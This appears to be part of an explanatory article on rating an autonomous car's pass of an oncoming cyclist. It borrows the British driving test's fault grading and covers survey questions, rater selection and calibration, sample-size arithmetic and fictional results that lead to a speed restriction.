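### Grading faults like a driving examiner

The acceptable set can show that passing at 15 mph was wrong, but not how serious the mistake was. The British driving test has a practical way to grade this. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) document *11. Guide to assessment and marking* bases the severity of a fault on how far the driver departed from the expected standard and on "the circumstances at that time".

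Driving examiners ignore trivial faults and sort the rest into three grades. A driving fault falls short of competent driving but doesn't compromise safety. A serious fault is potentially dangerous or breaks the law, and a dangerous fault puts someone or something in actual danger. A candidate fails after one serious or dangerous fault, or after 16 driving faults. A driving fault can also become serious if the candidate keeps repeating it, according to Ready to Pass' *Driving test marking, faults and results*.

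Several points in DVSA's guidance count against the car. When two vehicles meet on a narrow road, reacting late is an example of a driving fault, while driving on and putting others at risk when the driver clearly should have given way is a serious fault. According to the guidance, cyclists also need as much space as other vehicles because they can wobble or swerve suddenly, and stopping can take twice as long in the wet.

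Too much caution can also be a fault. DVSA's examples of serious faults include stopping and waiting when it is safe and reasonable to go. The questions about the car must therefore let raters say that it was too slow.

Driving examiners ask whether a fault would fail the candidate if the rest of the drive had been perfect. Good driving elsewhere therefore cannot make up for a severe fault, whereas it can when scores are averaged. Suppose one car scores 9 out of 10 on nine streets and 2 on the tenth, where it nearly hits a cyclist. Its average is 8.3, which is higher than that of a car that scores 8 on every street and never endangers anybody.

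Examiners also record a dangerous fault even when they prevent the collision themselves. A developer should do the same when a safety driver brakes or a cyclist swerves out of the way.

However, a single rater's mark shouldn't automatically fail a car, because that person may have misread the scene. In the cyclist assessment, if any rater answers "actually dangerous", the recording goes to three trained reviewers. They look at the moment the rater marked and at the sensor data, then confirm or reject the claim and record their reasons.

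### The four questions

Francis and colleagues warn that people answer long surveys less reliably. They also suggest answers that respond directly to each question, such as "somewhat unsafe" to "How safe was the robot's motion?", instead of levels of agreement with a statement. The cyclist assessment has only four questions:

1. **While the recording is paused:** Which of these actions would be acceptable? (Wait behind the parked cars, pass at walking pace, pass at 15 mph, carry on at 20 mph.)
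2. **After the rest of the recording:** How was the car's speed as it passed? (Much too slow, slightly too slow, about right, slightly too fast, much too fast.)
3. How much room did the car leave the cyclist? (Far too little, slightly too little, enough, more than necessary.)
4. What was the most serious fault? (None, minor, potentially dangerous, actually dangerous.) Mark when it happened and say why in one sentence.

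Raters answer separate questions about the system's speed and the room it left, so the developer can see what to fix. They can answer "can't tell" to any question, and raters who choose it explain what they couldn't see.

### Choosing and training raters

The raters are 24 people who cycle regularly and 24 drivers who don't cycle. The drivers know what it is like to meet a cyclist on a narrow street, but they are proxy raters for how the pass would feel on a bicycle. The developer reports the two groups separately.

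None of the raters works for the developer. Researchers told Francis and colleagues that people new to robots tolerated fewer errors than robotics researchers did, while the staff who looked after the robots tolerated the most. Some of the researchers they spoke to had seen robots hit visitors after performing well around the development team, whose members had probably learned, without realising it, to keep out of the robots' way.

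Before they start, raters practise using the controls and reading the car's speed, and learn what each answer means. They also answer a few factual questions, such as whether the car crossed a line on the road. A rater who gets most of these wrong either needs more practice or isn't paying attention. Each rater sees recordings from 20 streets in a random order, with three of them shown twice to check how consistent the rater is.

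Removing raters because they disagree with the others can make agreement look stronger than it is. Suppose 18 of 24 people say the car left enough room and six say it didn't. Two randomly chosen raters would agree 61% of the time. If the developer removes the six as outliers, agreement rises to 100%, but nobody's judgement has improved and the data no longer include any objections.

Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues ran this risk when they dropped six raters who were too far from the group's average. They sensibly calculated that average only from the raters who had been most consistent with themselves. But they say they wanted to remove both "erratic and atypical ratings", and an atypical rater in the cyclist assessment might be the only one who cycles with a child on the back of the bike.

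Training can have the same effect without removing anybody, for instance if the instructor's examples all treat 0.7 metres as enough room. Removing disputed cases can also make a system look better. When Sun and colleagues left out the cases on which FluidTest's raters disagreed, one small model's accuracy rose from 72% to 100%.

Whether to calibrate raters depends on what the developer wants to know. DVSA trains examiners to a uniform standard because candidates should get the same result from any examiner. The three reviewers need similar training because they apply a written definition of danger. The 48 cyclists and drivers are there to show what people accept, so they should not be taught which passes are acceptable. The developer should keep the answers raters gave before any discussion and report agreement before and after it. The CoLT-Drive figures are more informative because they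 come from before the discussion.

### How many raters are enough?

Three people can be enough to apply a clear definition but are too few to measure public opinion. If the public were evenly divided on whether an action was acceptable, three randomly chosen people would all agree a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³).

For larger groups, this formula gives an approximate 95% margin of error, where *p* is the share who give an answer and *n* is the number of raters:

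$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table applies it to an even split. The last column gives the chance of missing a minority view altogether, which is 0.9ⁿ if one person in ten holds it.

| Raters | Margin for a 50–50 split | Chance that nobody represents a 10% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | ±40 points | 53% |
| 24 | ±20 points | 8% |
| 96 | ±10 points | less than 0.01% |
| 384 | ±5 points | practically zero |

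Halving the margin of error takes four times as many raters, so the developer has to decide how precise the estimate needs to be. The formula also assumes that raters are a random sample of the people whose opinions matter. Recruiting all 384 raters from a racing club would give a precise estimate of club members' opinions instead.

More raters can't make up for too few streets either. Ratings from 48 people can show fairly well how others would judge this recording, but not how the car behaves on the next wet street, so the assessment includes recordings from 20 streets.

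### The results and the decision

These are the fictional answers on the most serious fault in the pass:

| Most serious fault | Cyclists | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 |
| Minor | 5 | 9 |
| Potentially dangerous | 14 | 4 |
| Actually dangerous | 1 | 0 |
| Can't tell | 2 | 3 |

Combining the groups would hide the problem. Of the 43 people who gave a judgement, 24 saw at most a minor fault, so the car would pass by majority vote. Scoring the four grades from 0 to 3 gives an average of 1.2, which is close to "minor".

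Among the cyclists who gave a judgement, 15 of 22 (68%) called the pass potentially or actually dangerous. With a margin of about 19 points, the share among similar cyclists is probably between 49% and 88%. Even the lower figure is well above the 25% limit, so the developer doesn't need more cyclists to make this decision. Among drivers the share was 4 of 21 (19%), with a range of roughly 2% to 36%. The drivers' share could therefore be above or below the limit, but the rule requires only one group's share to exceed it. The formula is rough for groups this small, but more accurate methods lead to the same conclusions.

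One cyclist answered "actually dangerous" and marked the moment when the rider swerved slightly around a puddle. The three reviewers find that nobody had to brake hard or steer sharply to avoid a collision. They reject that answer, so the developer doesn't withhold the whole version. The swerve stays in the record because it shows how quickly 0.7 metres of clearance could be lost.

The other ratings help the developer decide what to change. Seventeen of the 24 cyclists thought the car was too fast, and 11 thought it left too little room. Before they knew what the car had done, raters had accepted these actions:

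| Action | Cyclists (of 24) | Drivers (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the parked cars | 23 | 21 |
| Pass at walking pace | 17 | 22 |
| Pass at 15 mph | 4 | 14 |
| Carry on at 20 mph | 0 | 1 |

The developer therefore stops the software from passing oncoming cyclists at 15 mph on wet streets this narrow, and has it wait behind the parked cars instead. A single recording justifies this restriction because waiting has little downside and nearly everyone accepts it, but it would not have justified approving passes at that speed on every wet street.

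Passing at walking pace is still undecided. Seven cyclists (29%) didn't accept it, but with a margin of error of 18 percentage points, the true share could be well below or well above a quarter. These cyclists also only imagined a slow pass. The developer could record one with a test rider and show the recording to 96 cyclists, which would halve the margin, though a result close to 25% might still leave the question open.

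Francis and colleagues recommend publishing distributions as well as averages. The developer's report should therefore include both tables, the conditions, the questions and the rules set in advance. It should also state how many raters the developer excluded and why, and show how the result would change if their answers were included.
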